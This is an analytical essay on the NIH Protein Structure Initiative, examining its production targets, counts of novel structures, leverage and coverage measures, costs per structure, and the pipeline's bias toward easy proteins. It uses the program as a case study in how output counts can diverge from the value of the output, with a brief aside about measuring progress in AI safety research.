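# The NIH Protein Structure Initiative and the risk of optimizing output counts

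## Protein structures and the plan to solve them in bulk

The Protein Structure Initiative (PSI) was a US research program that worked out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins in bulk. It ran from 2000 to 2015 and put nearly 7,000 structures into a public archive. Most of the money came from the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). In 2007 NIGMS asked a panel of outside scientists to assess the program. NIGMS's *Report of the Protein Structure Initiative Assessment Panel* appeared that December. The panel concluded that the centers were meeting their goals for producing new structures, and at a commendable rate, but that the large centers were "not cost-effective in terms of benefit to biomedical research".

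The two findings are compatible because the goals were largely for the number of new structures, and the centers delivered them. A little biology and the reasoning of the people who planned the program in 1998 and 1999 help explain why anyone expected those structures to be worth having.

### What a structure is and how researchers find one

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, in an order that a gene specifies. The chain folds, and what the protein can do depends heavily on its folded shape. Proteins digest food, carry oxygen in the blood and fight infection. NIGMS explained in a summary for the public that a protein's job often depends on tiny grooves, ridges and pockets on its surface. A *protein structure* is the three-dimensional arrangement of a protein's atoms, which researchers find by experiment.

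X-ray crystallography was the main method for solving protein structures during the PSI. The researcher makes the protein in quantity, usually by putting its gene into bacteria, then purifies it and tries to crystallize it. A crystal holds a vast number of copies of the molecule in a regular pattern, so an X-ray beam passing through it scatters into spots strong enough to measure. To recover the protein's shape, the researcher needs both the brightness of the spots and the phases of the scattered waves (how far each is out of step with the others). The researcher can find the phases by, for example, building selenium atoms into the protein and measuring at several wavelengths. A computer then uses the brightness and phases to calculate a map of where the electrons are, and the researcher fits the amino-acid chain into the map.

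Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) needs no crystal. The protein stays in solution inside a strong magnet, the radio signals of its atomic nuclei show which atoms lie near one another, and a computer looks for shapes that fit those distances. However, according to NIGMS's *Protein Structure Initiative Meeting*, the report of an April 1998 planning meeting, NMR then worked only for proteins up to about 30 kilodaltons, or roughly 270 amino acids. One spectrometer could collect data for about ten structures a year. A program would have needed 20 to 40 spectrometers running full time to match a single X-ray station at a synchrotron, the type of particle accelerator that produces the brightest X-ray beams.

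Both methods were expensive. *From Genes to Proteins*, an article in NIH's newsletter (Machalek 2001), put the average cost of a structure at $100,000 and the time to solve one at anywhere from weeks to years.

Researchers deposit their solved structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive that dates from 1971. By Machalek's account, it held about 14,000 structures in early 2001, of which an estimated 3,000 to 4,000 were unique. The rest were variations on shapes already in the archive, though often important ones, such as the same enzyme with a drug attached. Crystallography produced 88.8 percent of the structures deposited through the end of 2014, according to *Comparative assessment of crystallographic and cryo‐EM models in the Protein Data Bank* (Wlodawer, Rubach and colleagues, 2026). Cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules and needs no crystal, now seems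 likely to overtake crystallography, but most of its growth came after the PSI closed.

According to NIGMS (2007), the program's proponents argued for it by pointing out that the archive had grown impressively but the supply of new and unique structures had not kept pace.

### One structure, many models

The case for solving structures in bulk rests on the fact that proteins' shapes evolve more slowly than their sequences. Two proteins with a common ancestor may differ at most positions in the chain and still fold in nearly the same way. Biologists can therefore sort proteins into *sequence families*, groups whose amino-acid sequences are similar enough to imply a similar shape, and solve one member of each. They then build *homology models* of the other members. A program aligns the unsolved protein's sequence with that of its solved relative, copies the coordinates where the two correspond,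 and calculates the parts that differ. Working by families also lets an experimenter who cannot get one protein to crystallize switch to a related protein that does.

The accuracy of a homology model depends mostly on how close the relative is. Andrej Sali of Rockefeller University gave figures at a workshop on choosing targets that NIGMS held in February 1999. When the two sequences matched at half or more of their positions, the model came close to a low-resolution X-ray structure and was good enough to test how a small molecule might fit. At about 35 percent agreement, 85 percent of the backbone positions were within 3.5 ångströms (about a third of a nanometer) of their correct places, and a biologist could often locate a binding site. Below 30 percent, sometimes fewer than half of the positions were that close. Sali pointed out that even these models had the right overall fold, and that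 the fold alone often gave a fair idea of the protein's biochemical function.

Researchers can infer a lot about a protein's structure from the solved structure of a close relative, but much less from that of a distant one. Anyone who wants to cover all proteins this way has to decide how distant a relative can be and still be useful, and that choice determines how many structures must be solved.

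### The arithmetic of 1998

Participants at the April 1998 meeting in Bethesda, Maryland, started from the estimate at the time of about 100,000 human proteins. (Biologists now put the number of human protein-coding genes at around 20,000.) Solving 100,000 structures was out of reach for the foreseeable future, but grouping proteins whose sequences agreed at 25 to 35 percent of positions would cut the number to about 10,000 families. More sensitive comparisons might reduce that by another factor of two or three, to 3,000–5,000 *superfamilies*, sets of proteins that share a shape although their sequences no longer look clearly related. All of these would use only about 1,000 *folds*, the basic patterns in which a chain can wind.

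Experimenters had already found about 350 folds and 1,200 superfamilies, so by the lowest estimate, filling the gaps would take at least 2,000 new structures. The participants thought a coordinated effort could produce several thousand in five to ten years, and they hoped for a table of folds as simple and powerful as the periodic table.

The participants in NIGMS's meeting knew that supplying usable models would take more structures than cataloging shapes. Experience with familiar proteins suggested that modelers would need three to five solved members of a family, rather than one, before prediction became generally practical. The estimate rose further at the 1999 workshop. Sali wanted every known sequence to be at least 30 percent identical to a solved structure, which he thought would require at least 10,000 targets. A graph in NIGMS's workshop report gave a similar figure. With the threshold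 at 35 percent, experimenters would have to solve about one protein in every 10 to 16, or some 12,000 of the roughly 200,000 distinct sequences then known. The participants set a joint challenge for laboratories worldwide of "10,000 structures within 5 years". By 2001 the plan was to solve 10,000 in ten years.

The gap between 2,000 structures and 10,000 comes mostly from what people wanted the structures for, not from any new discovery about proteins. Finding one example of every shape takes far fewer structures than building dependable models of most proteins.

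The program also used the 30 percent threshold when counting its structures. NIGMS's *Protein Structure Initiative (Pilot Phase) Fact Sheet* defined a structure as unique (or *novel*, the more common word) if it shared less than 30 percent of its sequence with other known proteins. This made sense for the planners' purposes, because each such structure made it possible to model more proteins, but a structure counted as unique whether or not any biologist was interested in those proteins.

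The 1998 participants expected at least 20 percent of gene products to be membrane proteins, which were very hard to crystallize. They suggested solving the "easy ones" first and returning to the difficult cases later.

### The genome as precedent

The planners' model was the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the complete sequence of human DNA. When sequencing was hard, biologists sequenced only the stretches of DNA that already interested them. As it became routine and cheap, they found it informative to sequence everything, including regions with no known function, and by 1998 few people still doubted the value of complete genomes. The planners expected the same to happen with protein structures. Their approach, which they called *structural genomics*, was to solve structures in bulk, choosing targets from genome sequences rather than to answer a question about a particular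 protein. They conceded that a structure cost far more than the sequence of a gene, but expected each structure to be useful for a whole family of proteins.

The comparison with the human genome was weaker than it looked, because nobody knew how many protein families there were. The genome has a definite length, a little over 3 billion bases, so a running count of sequenced bases also shows what fraction is done. Participants in the 1998 meeting said they could not give a definitive number of protein families until sequencers had covered more complex organisms, and their summary gave a range of 3,000 to 10,000. A program that counts structures against such an uncertain total can report how many it has solved, but it has a much harder time saying how far along it is.

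Scientists also disagreed early on about what a structure would tell a biologist. At the 1999 workshop, Gregory Petsko of Brandeis University warned against overselling the immediate promise for drug design. He showed what NIGMS's report calls "sobering examples" of structures that had given no significant insight into what the protein does, and he argued for studying function as well. John Moult of the University of Maryland was more hopeful. He said that researchers who had solved proteins of unknown function could usually work out the primary function, such as the class of enzyme, without much trouble, though they would often need other experiments to confirm it and fill in the details.

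NIGMS kept the two jobs separate in the program it built. According to its published answers to common questions, grants to the PSI's centers paid for determining structures but not for functional studies. Scientists with ordinary NIGMS project grants could apply for supplements if a PSI structure interested them. In Moult's view, this was a sensible division of labor, but if Petsko was right, it left the harder half of the work to scientists who chose to take it on.

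### Three phases and their cost

NIGMS made its first large awards in September 2000, to seven groups, and later added two more. These nine pilot centers made up PSI-1, which was meant to test whether anyone could build a production line from gene sequence to finished structure. They also solved more than 1,100 structures.

PSI-2 was the production phase. According to NIH's *RFA GM 10 005*, a later call for grant applications, it aimed to solve enough structures across the range of proteins that scientists could reliably model most of the rest from the most similar solved ones. NIGMS's *Protein Structure Initiative (Production Phase) Fact Sheet* lists 14 centers: four large ones producing structures in volume, six specialized ones developing methods for difficult proteins, two for homology modeling, one for storing materials, and one for publishing data. The third phase, PSI:Biology, kept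 four large centers but paired them with biologists who needed particular structures. NIH's announcement, reprinted by Technology Networks, set a ceiling of $290 million, including up to $140 million for those four centers and up to $75 million for eight partner groups. In 2013, NIH decided not to renew the program after this phase.

| Phase | Years | Centers or grants | Budget as announced | Total funding by the 2007 panel's accounting |
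|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI-1 (pilot) | 2000–2005 | 9 centers | $270 million | $340.6 million |
| PSI-2 (production) | 2005–2010 | 14 centers | $325 million | $424.8 million (projected) |
| PSI:Biology | 2010–2015 | 23 grants | up to $290 million | none (the phase began later) |

The two sets of figures differ by about a quarter, and the sources partly explain why. NIGMS listed its yearly support for the nine pilot centers as $30 million, $40 million, $53 million, and $71 million in each of the last two years. The total is $265 million, so the announced $270 million seems to cover little besides the centers. The 2007 panel counted total funding, including an exceptional $107.7 million in fiscal year 2003, when much of the money went into beamlines, the stations at a synchrotron where the X-rays meet the crystals. Jeremy Berg, then the director of NIGMS, objected in his preface to the panel's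 report that its budget information included related NIGMS investments as well as the centers. He put the cost of the 14 PSI-2 centers at about $65 million a year, which over five years comes to the announced $325 million.

The narrower accounting gives $595 million for the first two phases. This fits the standfirst of *The Protein Structure Initiative, Five Years Later*, by John Norvell, who was a program director at NIGMS, which describes a "10-year, $600 million effort". The panel's accounting gives $765.4 million. If the third phase reached its ceiling, the whole program cost between about $885 million and $1.06 billion. The centers' budgets are the right figures for judging the centers, but the cost of the production line should also include the new beamlines it relied on.

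The total number of structures the PSI produced is uncertain, even though the program counted them carefully. Michalska and Joachimiak (2021), in *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank*, write that the PSI had produced more than 9,400 by its end. Andrzej Joachimiak led one of the large centers, so he was well placed to know. But the PSI-funded groups in the article's table of the 20 most productive structural genomics groups add up to only about 6,900. The table leaves out smaller groups, but these could hardly account for the other 2,500 structures, since the smallest group listed had 52. Perhaps the higher figure includes deposits from affiliated projects. The lower figure is safer for the centers themselves.

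### The question for AI safety

The planners expected each structure to represent a protein family, so that modelers could work out the structures of the other members and biologists could learn something from the models. NIGMS could count new structures every quarter at almost no expense, but it had no comparable way to count what biologists had learned. An *output count* measures progress by adding up finished items, regardless of what anyone uses them for, and a large program can hardly manage without one. When does such a count stop tracking the value of the output?

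AI safety research, which tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, may face the same problem. A funder or laboratory could run it as a *directed program*, setting the goals and coordinating the teams itself instead of funding projects that investigators propose. It would then need to know, long before the program ended, whether the work was making AI systems safer. What should it measure instead of papers, which are at least as easy to count as proteins?

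## The production targets and what the counts showed

NIGMS set numerical goals for the program before anyone had built a production line. When it announced the first seven pilot grants in 2000, Norvell said he expected each center to solve 100 to 200 structures a year by its fifth year, according to a news release from Berkeley Lab, which received one of the grants. At that rate, the seven centers together would have solved 700 to 1,400 structures a year.

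The pilot centers fell well short of their production targets. Members of the program's advisory committee visited all nine in early 2003 and reported in NIGMS's *Report to NIH Council on the Overall Progress* that no center could yet solve 100 structures a year and that several had solved about 50 in total. The committee was still encouraged, but it called 200 a year "a formidable challenge". In the last ten months of the pilot phase, the nine centers together solved about 450 structures, a rate of about 60 a year per center.

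### What NIGMS asked for in 2004

NIGMS kept the higher figure anyway. In *Large-Scale Centers for the Protein Structure Initiative* (2004), NIH's call for applications to run the big production centers, the institute expected each center to solve about 200 unique structures a year from the easier proteins. The average pilot center was then solving about 40. NIGMS also wanted the average cost of a structure to fall to about $50,000, including overheads. The scientists it had consulted generally agreed that the program could produce 4,000 to 5,000 structures in five years.

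NIGMS planned for up to five centers. If each solved 200 structures a year, five centers would solve 5,000 in five years, which was consistent with the program's overall goal. Each center could request up to $12 million in its first year, or up to $60,000 per structure at the target rate. NIGMS funded four large centers, which would have solved only 4,000 structures, the bottom of the target range, even if all of them had met the annual target.

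The planners of 1999 had wanted about 10,000 structures. The number fell because NIGMS had loosened its definition of a family. With *fine granularity* (the call's term), for example a threshold of 30 percent sequence identity, there are many small families, and each needs its own structure. With *coarse granularity*, biologists sort the same proteins into fewer, larger families using a search program such as PSI-BLAST, which detects distant relationships that a direct comparison of two sequences misses. Fewer structures will then cover the proteins, but the models of distant members are only moderately accurate. NIGMS chose coarse granularity for most of the work. Each center would devote 60 to 70 percent of its effort to large families, 15 to 20 percent to a biomedical theme it chose, and 15 to 20 percent to proteins that other scientists proposed.

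NIH's program directors would negotiate milestones for throughput and cost with each center, and could recommend reducing or withholding funds from any center that missed them. Reviewers scored the applications on NIH's usual criteria plus ten more written for this call. Most of the ten concerned production, such as a record of solving unique structures in volume, assurances about meeting the production goals, and plans for raising throughput and cutting costs. One covered the merit of the biomedical project and another the sharing of results and materials. None covered whether anybody had used the structures the applicants had already solved. When NIGMS staff chose among well-rated applications, structural coverage came "foremost among the program goals", according to NIGMS's *Protein Structure Initiative*, a page of answers for applicants.

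NIGMS's call listed lessons from the pilot phase, including that the program should have more impact on the wider scientific community. The call attached numbers to throughput and cost but not to this lesson.

### The raw count

The simplest measure is the number of structures the centers deposited in the Protein Data Bank. Robert Service's 2008 news feature in Science gives the running total.

| Date | Total structures | Added since previous date |
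|---|---|---|
| September 2000 | 50 | |
| September 2001 | 96 | 46 |
| September 2002 | 203 | 107 |
| September 2003 | 418 | 215 |
| September 2004 | 797 | 379 |
| July 2005 | 1,249 | 452 (10 months) |
| July 2006 | 1,753 | 504 |
| July 2007 | 2,500 | 747 |
| March 2008 | 2,943 | 443 (8 months) |

The total starts at 50 structures in the month of the first awards, probably because most centers listed some they had solved before the money arrived. Yearly output then roughly doubled until 2004. By early 2008 the four large centers averaged 135 structures a year each, about a third below the target of 200. The best of them, Joachimiak's Midwest Center for Structural Genomics, solved about 180.

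In *Structural genomics is the largest contributor of novel structural leverage* (2009), Nair, Liu and colleagues expected the large centers to produce a little over 3,000 structures in the five years of PSI-2. NIGMS had hoped for at least 4,000. The PSI-funded groups listed by Michalska and Joachimiak had deposited nearly 7,000 structures by the program's end in 2015. That implies about 550 a year after March 2008, so the early growth did not continue.

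The centers were producing novel structures faster than anyone else, and their pace was increasing, but they were not reaching the numbers in the 2004 call. The 2007 panel's verdict that they were meeting their goals therefore needs qualification.

### New structures and near repeats

In a raw count, a slight variant of a protein already in the archive counts as much as a protein unlike anything there. NIGMS wanted novel structures, and it reported in its 2004 call that they made up over 70 percent of the pilot centers' output.

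Chandonia and Brenner (2006), in *The Impact of Structural Genomics*, checked this by comparing the sequence of every structure that the world's structural genomics centers had reported through January 2005 with everything solved earlier. They did the same for the output of ordinary laboratories. The PSI's nine centers had solved 1,043 distinct protein chains, of which 597 were novel at the 30 percent threshold. That is 57 percent, well below NIGMS's figure. Only two of the nine centers were above 70 percent, and one was at about 30. Timing may explain part of the gap, since another laboratory sometimes solved a related protein first but released the structure late. Chandonia and Brenner also pointed out that a center might reasonably finish a nearly complete structure even after a related one appeared.

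Still, 57 percent is far more than the 11 percent that ordinary laboratories achieved. The contrast holds with families from Pfam, a database that curators maintain by hand. About 20 percent of PSI structures were the first from their Pfam family, against 5 percent of structures from ordinary laboratories. (Chandonia and Brenner worked with the Berkeley pilot center, which had the highest share of new families, but anyone could repeat their comparison from public data.)

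The program fell short of an earlier prediction. In 2000 Brenner and Michael Levitt of Stanford University estimated that centers could raise the share of new folds and superfamilies to about 40 percent by avoiding relatives of known structures. The PSI centers reached 16 percent, based on structures released by May 2004, compared with 4 percent for ordinary laboratories. A protein whose sequence looks new often turns out to have a familiar shape. *1,000 structures and more from the MCSG*, a review of the Midwest center's work, reports this for many targets selected as likely new folds.

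Levitt's measure, the *weighted chain count*, is more lenient than a yes-or-no threshold. A protein chain with no close relatives in the archive counts in full, and one that is at least 25 percent identical to related structures counts for less. According to NIGMS, 71 percent of the chains the PSI had solved between 2000 and August 2007 were novel on this measure, compared with 16 percent for all work outside the four large centers. This was the strongest number in the program's favor, and Levitt also sat on the 2007 panel that judged the program.

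Chandonia and Brenner reported that structural genomics centers worldwide, including a large Japanese one, accounted for about half of the first structures from Pfam families. The PSI supplied about two-thirds of that half, or a third of the total. Service cited them but mistakenly reported that PSI centers accounted for about half of the world's new structures.

It is unclear whether ordinary laboratories would have solved these structures anyway. Since 1999, laboratories worldwide had been solving the first structure of about 20 Pfam families a month, and the rate did not rise when the centers started work. The centers' contribution grew while that of ordinary laboratories shrank. Other biologists may have left new families to the centers, which published their target lists partly to prevent duplicate work. Or biologists may have been losing interest in new families regardless, with the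 centers making up the difference.

The second explanation is probably the more important one. Since at least 1995, five years before the PSI began, new families had made up a shrinking share of the protein domains (the separately folding parts of a protein) that ordinary laboratories solved. But some displacement also seems likely, and to that extent the count of novel structures overstates what the program added.

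The decline also shows how differently most structural biologists chose their work. According to Chandonia and Brenner, more than 70 percent of the domains that ordinary laboratories had solved in the previous ten years came from a new experiment on a protein whose structure was already known. The researchers might have mutated the protein, attached a small molecule to it, or caught it in a complex with others. Such work scores little or nothing on a measure of novelty, although biologists often use it to find out what a protein does.

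### How many proteins each structure let modelers reach

Counting novel structures also ignores family size. The first structure from a family of 3,000 proteins scores the same as the first from a family of three, although it makes far more models possible. In 2007 Jinfeng Liu, Gaetano Montelione and Burkhard Rost proposed a measure that takes family size into account, and they used it with Nair and other colleagues to assess the program. They define a structure's *novel leverage* as the number of proteins that researchers could model for the first time when that structure appeared.

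To calculate novel leverage, Nair and colleagues used a February 2008 copy of UniProt, a public database of protein sequences, which held about 5.7 million proteins. They used PSI-BLAST to find which of these matched a structure in the archive along at least 50 consecutive amino acids, and accepted a match only if the expected number of equally good matches by chance was below 10⁻¹⁰. They credited each protein to the earliest structure that matched it. If a structure matches 500 proteins and earlier structures already matched 450 of them, its novel leverage is 50.

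On this measure the program did very well. From July 2005 to September 2008, the PSI contributed almost 9 percent of the world's new structures. Structures from all sources made it possible to model about 459,000 more proteins in that period, and PSI structures accounted for 135,000 of these, or about 30 percent. Over eight years, the average PSI structure had more than four times the novel leverage of the average non-PSI structure. Many of the paper's authors worked at PSI centers, and Montelione was a prominent defender of the program, but the method is described in enough detail for a skeptic to repeat it.

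*Trends in structural coverage of the protein universe* (Khafizov, Madrid-Aliste and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar pattern for structural genomics worldwide, which supplied about half of the new coverage with about a tenth of the new structures.

Novel leverage is an improvement because it counts something the planners had wanted from the start. But the count depends on what qualifies as a model. Nair and colleagues acknowledged that no single threshold is right, since a rough model is enough for some purposes and useless for others, and they warned that different groups might get widely different results from the same data. A year earlier, Service's article had cited an estimate that PSI structures had made just over 40,000 models possible, less than a third of the number Nair and colleagues reported for PSI-2 alone.

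The rule of 50 amino acids is also generous. Over three-quarters of natural proteins seem to contain more than one domain, and a protein counts as newly modeled when a structure matches just one of them. But a structure gets no credit for improving a model that was already possible, though a biologist working on that protein might value the improvement more than a first rough model of something else. Nair and colleagues said they had not yet found a convincing way to measure this benefit.

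They also listed other measures developed for the program, including the number of structures that suggested a new, testable hypothesis about what a protein does. This count is much closer to what biologists wanted, but someone would have to judge the structures one by one, whereas a computer can calculate novel leverage for the entire archive.

### What a structure cost

Supporters of the program said it had cut the cost of a structure from about $250,000 in 2000 to about $66,000 in 2008. The 2007 panel put the cost at "nearly $100,000". Neither side showed its calculation, but changing which costs are included can produce estimates close to both figures.

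The calculation uses counts from July 2007, when the centers had solved 2,500 structures, 1,251 of them in the two years since PSI-2 began. The panel's accounts give total spending, and Berg's reply gives yearly figures of about $65 million for all 14 PSI-2 centers and $40 million for the four large ones. The table assumes these yearly figures held for both years.

| Spending included | Period | Spending | Structures | Cost per structure |
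|---|---|---|---|---|
| All PSI funding, with beamlines | 2000 to July 2007 | about $500 million | 2,500 | $200,000 |
| Centers only | 2000 to July 2007 | about $395 million | 2,500 | $158,000 |
| All PSI funding | July 2005 to July 2007 | about $160 million | 1,251 | $128,000 |
| All 14 centers | July 2005 to July 2007 | about $130 million | 1,251 | $104,000 |
| Four large centers | July 2005 to July 2007 | about $80 million | 1,251 | $64,000 |

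So the panel's figure roughly matches what all the centers together spent per structure in PSI-2, and the supporters' figure roughly matches what the large centers alone spent. The last row is somewhat too favorable to the large centers, because it credits them with structures that the specialized centers solved. At 135 structures a year each, the four large centers would have spent about $74,000 per structure.

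Which row of the table to use depends on the decision. If NIGMS was deciding whether to pay the large centers for another thousand structures, the lowest figure is roughly right, since the robots and beamlines already existed. For judging whether the whole investment was worthwhile, the relevant figure is $200,000, minus some amount for equipment and methods that other laboratories also used. All the averages in the table were above the $50,000 in the 2004 call.

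The comparison with ordinary laboratories is even less reliable. The $250,000 figure was the low end of an estimate presented to NIGMS's advisory council in 2003 for structures solved under a standard NIH project grant, and nobody had published the method behind it. Such a grant also pays for training and for studying what the protein does. The panel estimated that at most two-thirds of a typical structural biology laboratory's funding went to work comparable to the PSI's, and it considered half more realistic. That would put the cost of the structure itself at about $125,000 to $167,000. A structure from the large centers therefore cost around half as much as one from an ordinary laboratory, rather than a quarter.

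In the last year of Chandonia and Brenner's study, the pilot centers spent an average of $138,000 per structure, or 46 to 59 percent of the estimated cost in an ordinary laboratory. But the centers were solving smaller proteins, and after adjusting for size, Chandonia and Brenner put the proportion at 66 to 85 percent. They urged great caution about all these figures. Collaborators outside the centers had covered some of the costs, which made the centers look cheaper, while spending on new equipment had not yet paid off, which made them look more expensive.

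The program's advantage was larger for novel structures, which were its goal. During the pilot phase, the PSI spent about $364,000 per novel structure, while ordinary laboratories spent between $532,000 and $1.9 million. Their figures were higher because most of their structures were not novel and were not meant to be. Dividing an ordinary laboratory's whole budget by its few novel structures ignores the value of everything else it learned.

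The choice of unit matters just as much. Chandonia and Brenner examined the laboratory of Thomas Steitz, best known for solving the structure of the larger part of the ribosome, which builds proteins in cells. The laboratory had a budget of about $1.5 million a year, roughly a quarter of an average PSI center's, and spent about $166,000 per structure. But its structures contained 12 different chains on average, so it spent only $14,000 per chain. The Midwest center, the most efficient in the PSI, spent $67,000 per structure in its best year, and most of its structures contained a single distinct chain. It was more than twice as efficient as Steitz's laboratory per structure, but less than a quarter as efficient per chain.

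### The growing number of families

To estimate how much work remained, the program needed to know what share of all proteins its structures covered. It could not estimate the remaining work from structure counts, novelty, leverage or cost per structure. The panel's harshest criticism concerned coverage.

*The Sorcerer II Global Ocean Sampling Expedition* (Yooseph et al., 2007) analyzed the proteins encoded in DNA from seawater along with those already in databases, over 10 million distinct sequences in all. From these, the panel put the number of protein families at 300,000. It estimated, crudely by its own account, that about 10,000 families had a member of known structure and that the PSI had supplied about 15 percent of these, or 1,500. Without the PSI, about 291,500 families would have had no known structure, so the program had covered roughly half of one percent of them. At that pace,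 covering the remaining 290,000 would take well over a thousand years.

The gap was also widening. The number of families was growing almost in proportion to the number of sequences, and the panel concluded that the program was open-ended and could never reach full coverage.

Berg did not dispute that the number of families was growing. He replied that most of the new ones had only one or a few members identified, and that most newly found sequences belonged to already known families. Because the program was aiming at large families, he thought it could still cover a substantial share of proteins.

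As an invented example, suppose that biologists know 1,000 proteins. Five large families have 160 members each, and the other 200 proteins form 100 families of two. A program solves the structure of one protein in each large family and then stops. Biologists later find another 1,000 proteins through sequencing, of which 800 belong to the five large families and 200 form 100 new families of two.

| | Families with a structure | Share of families | Proteins in those families | Share of proteins |
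|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new sequences | 5 of 105 | 4.8% | 800 of 1,000 | 80% |
| After the new sequences | 5 of 205 | 2.4% | 1,600 of 2,000 | 80% |

The program has barely begun to cover protein families and is falling behind, but it has covered four-fifths of proteins, and that share is holding steady without any new structures.

Real proteins are distributed less unevenly, but the pattern is the same. Yooseph and colleagues themselves noted that in March 2005 only 36 percent of Pfam families had a known structure, yet those families could be used to infer the fold of about 51 percent of the proteins then known from bacteria and other simple cells. An analysis of 203 complete genomes, described in the Midwest center's review, also supports Berg. The number of families kept growing, but a large share of proteins belonged to relatively few of them, and structures for fewer than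 a thousand more Pfam families might give reasonable coverage.

Later data also supported Berg's position on the count. Khafizov and colleagues found that structural coverage, measured by amino acids, had risen from 30 to 40 percent over ten years, even though sequencing was advancing rapidly. The panel, by contrast, had seen "no real progress" in closing the gap between families and structures. It had also described PSI-2 as aiming for a structure for every family at 30 percent identity, although NIGMS had chosen large families at coarse granularity in its 2004 call.

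But his reply does not settle how useful the coverage was. One structure from a large family covers many proteins because the family includes distant relatives, and models of distant relatives are poor. Accepting weaker matches also raises coverage, even when no new structures are solved. The panel's deeper objection, which counting proteins instead of families does not answer, was that one structure from a family, even at 30 percent identity, did not reveal much about the specific function of the other members.

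Progress toward completion was also slow. In 2009, Nair and colleagues thought it might take about 15 more years to cover most of the sequences then in UniProt. Five years later, Khafizov and colleagues estimated that it would take up to 15 more years to reach about 55 percent coverage, which they considered necessary for significant insight into function. They thought it would take about twice as long without structural genomics. The two forecasts defined coverage differently, so they are not directly comparable, but the program was due to end in 2015 and was at best halfway through the task.

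### Citations as a rough sign of use

The measures improved over time. Novelty excluded the repeats included in a raw count, leverage gave more weight to large families, and coverage showed how much was left to do. But all of them can be calculated from an archive of structures and a database of sequences, so a structure could score highly on every measure even if no biologist ever looked at it.

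Chandonia and Brenner came closest to measuring use, by counting citations. They compared the 104 structures that structural genomics centers worldwide had deposited between September 2001 and August 2002 with 104 picked at random from ordinary laboratories in the same period. By November 2005, papers describing the centers' structures had an average of 11 citations, against 21 for the others. The medians were 4 and 11.5. One reason for the gap was that 34 of the centers' structures had no published paper, compared with 6 of the others.

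Citations are a crude measure of a structure's usefulness. A biologist may use a structure from the archive without citing a paper, especially if no paper describes it, and a passing citation counts as much as one from an experiment that depended on the structure. The centers' two most cited papers described a center's work as a whole rather than a particular structure, so the average for individual structures was probably even lower. Highly cited papers often include detailed studies of function, which NIGMS did not pay the pilot centers to do. Chandonia and Brenner also expected the full collection to be worth more than the sum of its structures, as had happened with genomes, and three years of citations could hardly test that.

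Chandonia and Brenner found that novel structures from ordinary laboratories were cited more than those laboratories' other structures, but they found no sign that novelty made any difference to citations of the centers' structures. The ordinary laboratories' novel structures were probably cited more because biologists who chose a new protein already had a reason to care about it.

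## How the production line favored proteins that were easy to solve

A biologist who studies one protein may keep working on it for years if it will not crystallize. The PSI's centers had to deliver hundreds of structures, so they generally switched to another protein when one failed. That is a reasonable way to run a production line, but it made the solved proteins a biased sample of all proteins, and a count of structures does not show this bias.

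### From a gene to a deposited structure

One of the four large PSI-2 centers, in New York, worked on a protein family called UPF0201, which occurs only in archaea (single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria). *UPF201 Archaeal Specific Family Members Reveal Structural Similarity to RNA-Binding Proteins* reports what happened to five of these proteins, all from microbes that live in very hot places.

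The large centers usually selected several related proteins from different organisms, because they could not tell in advance which would work. Staff then cloned each gene by copying it and inserting it into a piece of DNA that the bacterium *E. coli* can read, often adding the code for a short tag at one end of the protein. In the next step, expression, the bacteria multiplied and made the protein. Often they made too little, or the protein formed insoluble clumps. If enough of it stayed dissolved, staff broke the cells open and purified the protein by running the liquid through a column that binds the tag.

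Nobody can reliably predict which chemical conditions will make a protein crystallize, so robots test hundreds. The pilot center in Berkeley routinely tried 384 solutions at two temperatures, as Kim, Shin and colleagues explain in *Structural Genomics of Minimal Organisms*. Staff froze the best crystals and collected X-ray data from them at a synchrotron. Software then found the phases and, in favorable cases, built about 90 percent of the model. Staff finished and checked the model, then deposited it in the Protein Data Bank.

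Crystallizing the UPF0201 proteins took a lot of trial and error. The protein from *M. jannaschii* did not crystallize with the tag at either end, but it did after staff cut 30 amino acids off its tail. The one from *A. fulgidus* crystallized with the tag at one end but not at the other. Two proteins from *S. solfataricus* crystallized at full length, and one from *M. thermoautotrophicum* never crystallized. Nine versions of five proteins produced four structures.

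A researcher who needed the *M. thermoautotrophicum* protein would have had to keep trying or use a model instead, but the center needed only one member of the family, no matter which, and it got four.

### How many targets failed at each step

Kim and colleagues published the losses at every step for the Berkeley center, which aimed to cover nearly all the soluble proteins of two related bacteria with very small genomes.

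The center rejected many proteins before doing any experiments. In the selection round that Kim and colleagues describe, it started with the 677 proteins of *Mycoplasma pneumoniae* and dropped 412 that had relatives of known structure. It then dropped 136 of the remaining 265 because they looked hard to work with. Of these, 99 had segments that probably crossed a cell membrane, 21 were longer than 700 amino acids, and 16 had coiled or repetitive stretches. Finally, the center removed proteins whose genes *E. coli* would have misread, which left 82.

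For each of the 82, the center added as many as ten relatives from other microbes, which gave 386 targets. It gave priority to heat-loving and salt-loving species, whose proteins it expected to be easier to handle. For example, staff can partly purify a heat-resistant protein just by heating the cell extract.

| Step completed | Targets remaining | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 386 | |
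| Cloned | 318 | 18% |
| Expressed in soluble form | 261 | 18% |
| Purified | 191 | 27% |
| Crystallized | 104 | 46% |
| Structure solved | 93 | 11% |

About a quarter of the selected targets yielded a structure, which was unusually good. Kim and colleagues reported a lower success rate from clone to structure, about 16 percent, apparently because they counted only unique structures. That rate was about 5 percent before the center added rescue steps for proteins that failed.

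Success rates near 5 percent were common. *The structural genomics experimental pipeline*, an analysis of target lists from around the world, puts the chance of getting through each of cloning, expression, purification and crystallization at about 45 percent. No step was a clear bottleneck, but a target's chance of passing all four was only about 4 percent.

The Northeast Structural Genomics Consortium, which Gaetano Montelione directed, had similar results over its whole history. It reported cloning 25,924 targets, obtaining 13,946 in soluble form and purifying 6,493. According to Michalska and Joachimiak, it deposited 1,234 structures, fewer than one for every 20 targets cloned.

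NIGMS's archive of targets lists over 350,000 protein sequences that the program's centers said they would study. The program solved nearly 7,000 structures by one count and more than 9,400 by Michalska and Joachimiak's, which is 2 to 3 percent of the number of sequences listed. The remaining targets were not all failures, because centers stopped work on many when another laboratory solved a related protein and may never have started on others.

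At Berkeley, nearly all the losses came before a protein crystallized, and nine out of ten proteins that did crystallize yielded a structure. Participants in the 1998 planning meeting had told NIGMS that making the proteins might not be a bottleneck, and neither would growing crystals, as long as the program stuck mostly to soluble proteins. They thought interpreting the electron density maps would probably take the most time.

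### The proteins that dropped out

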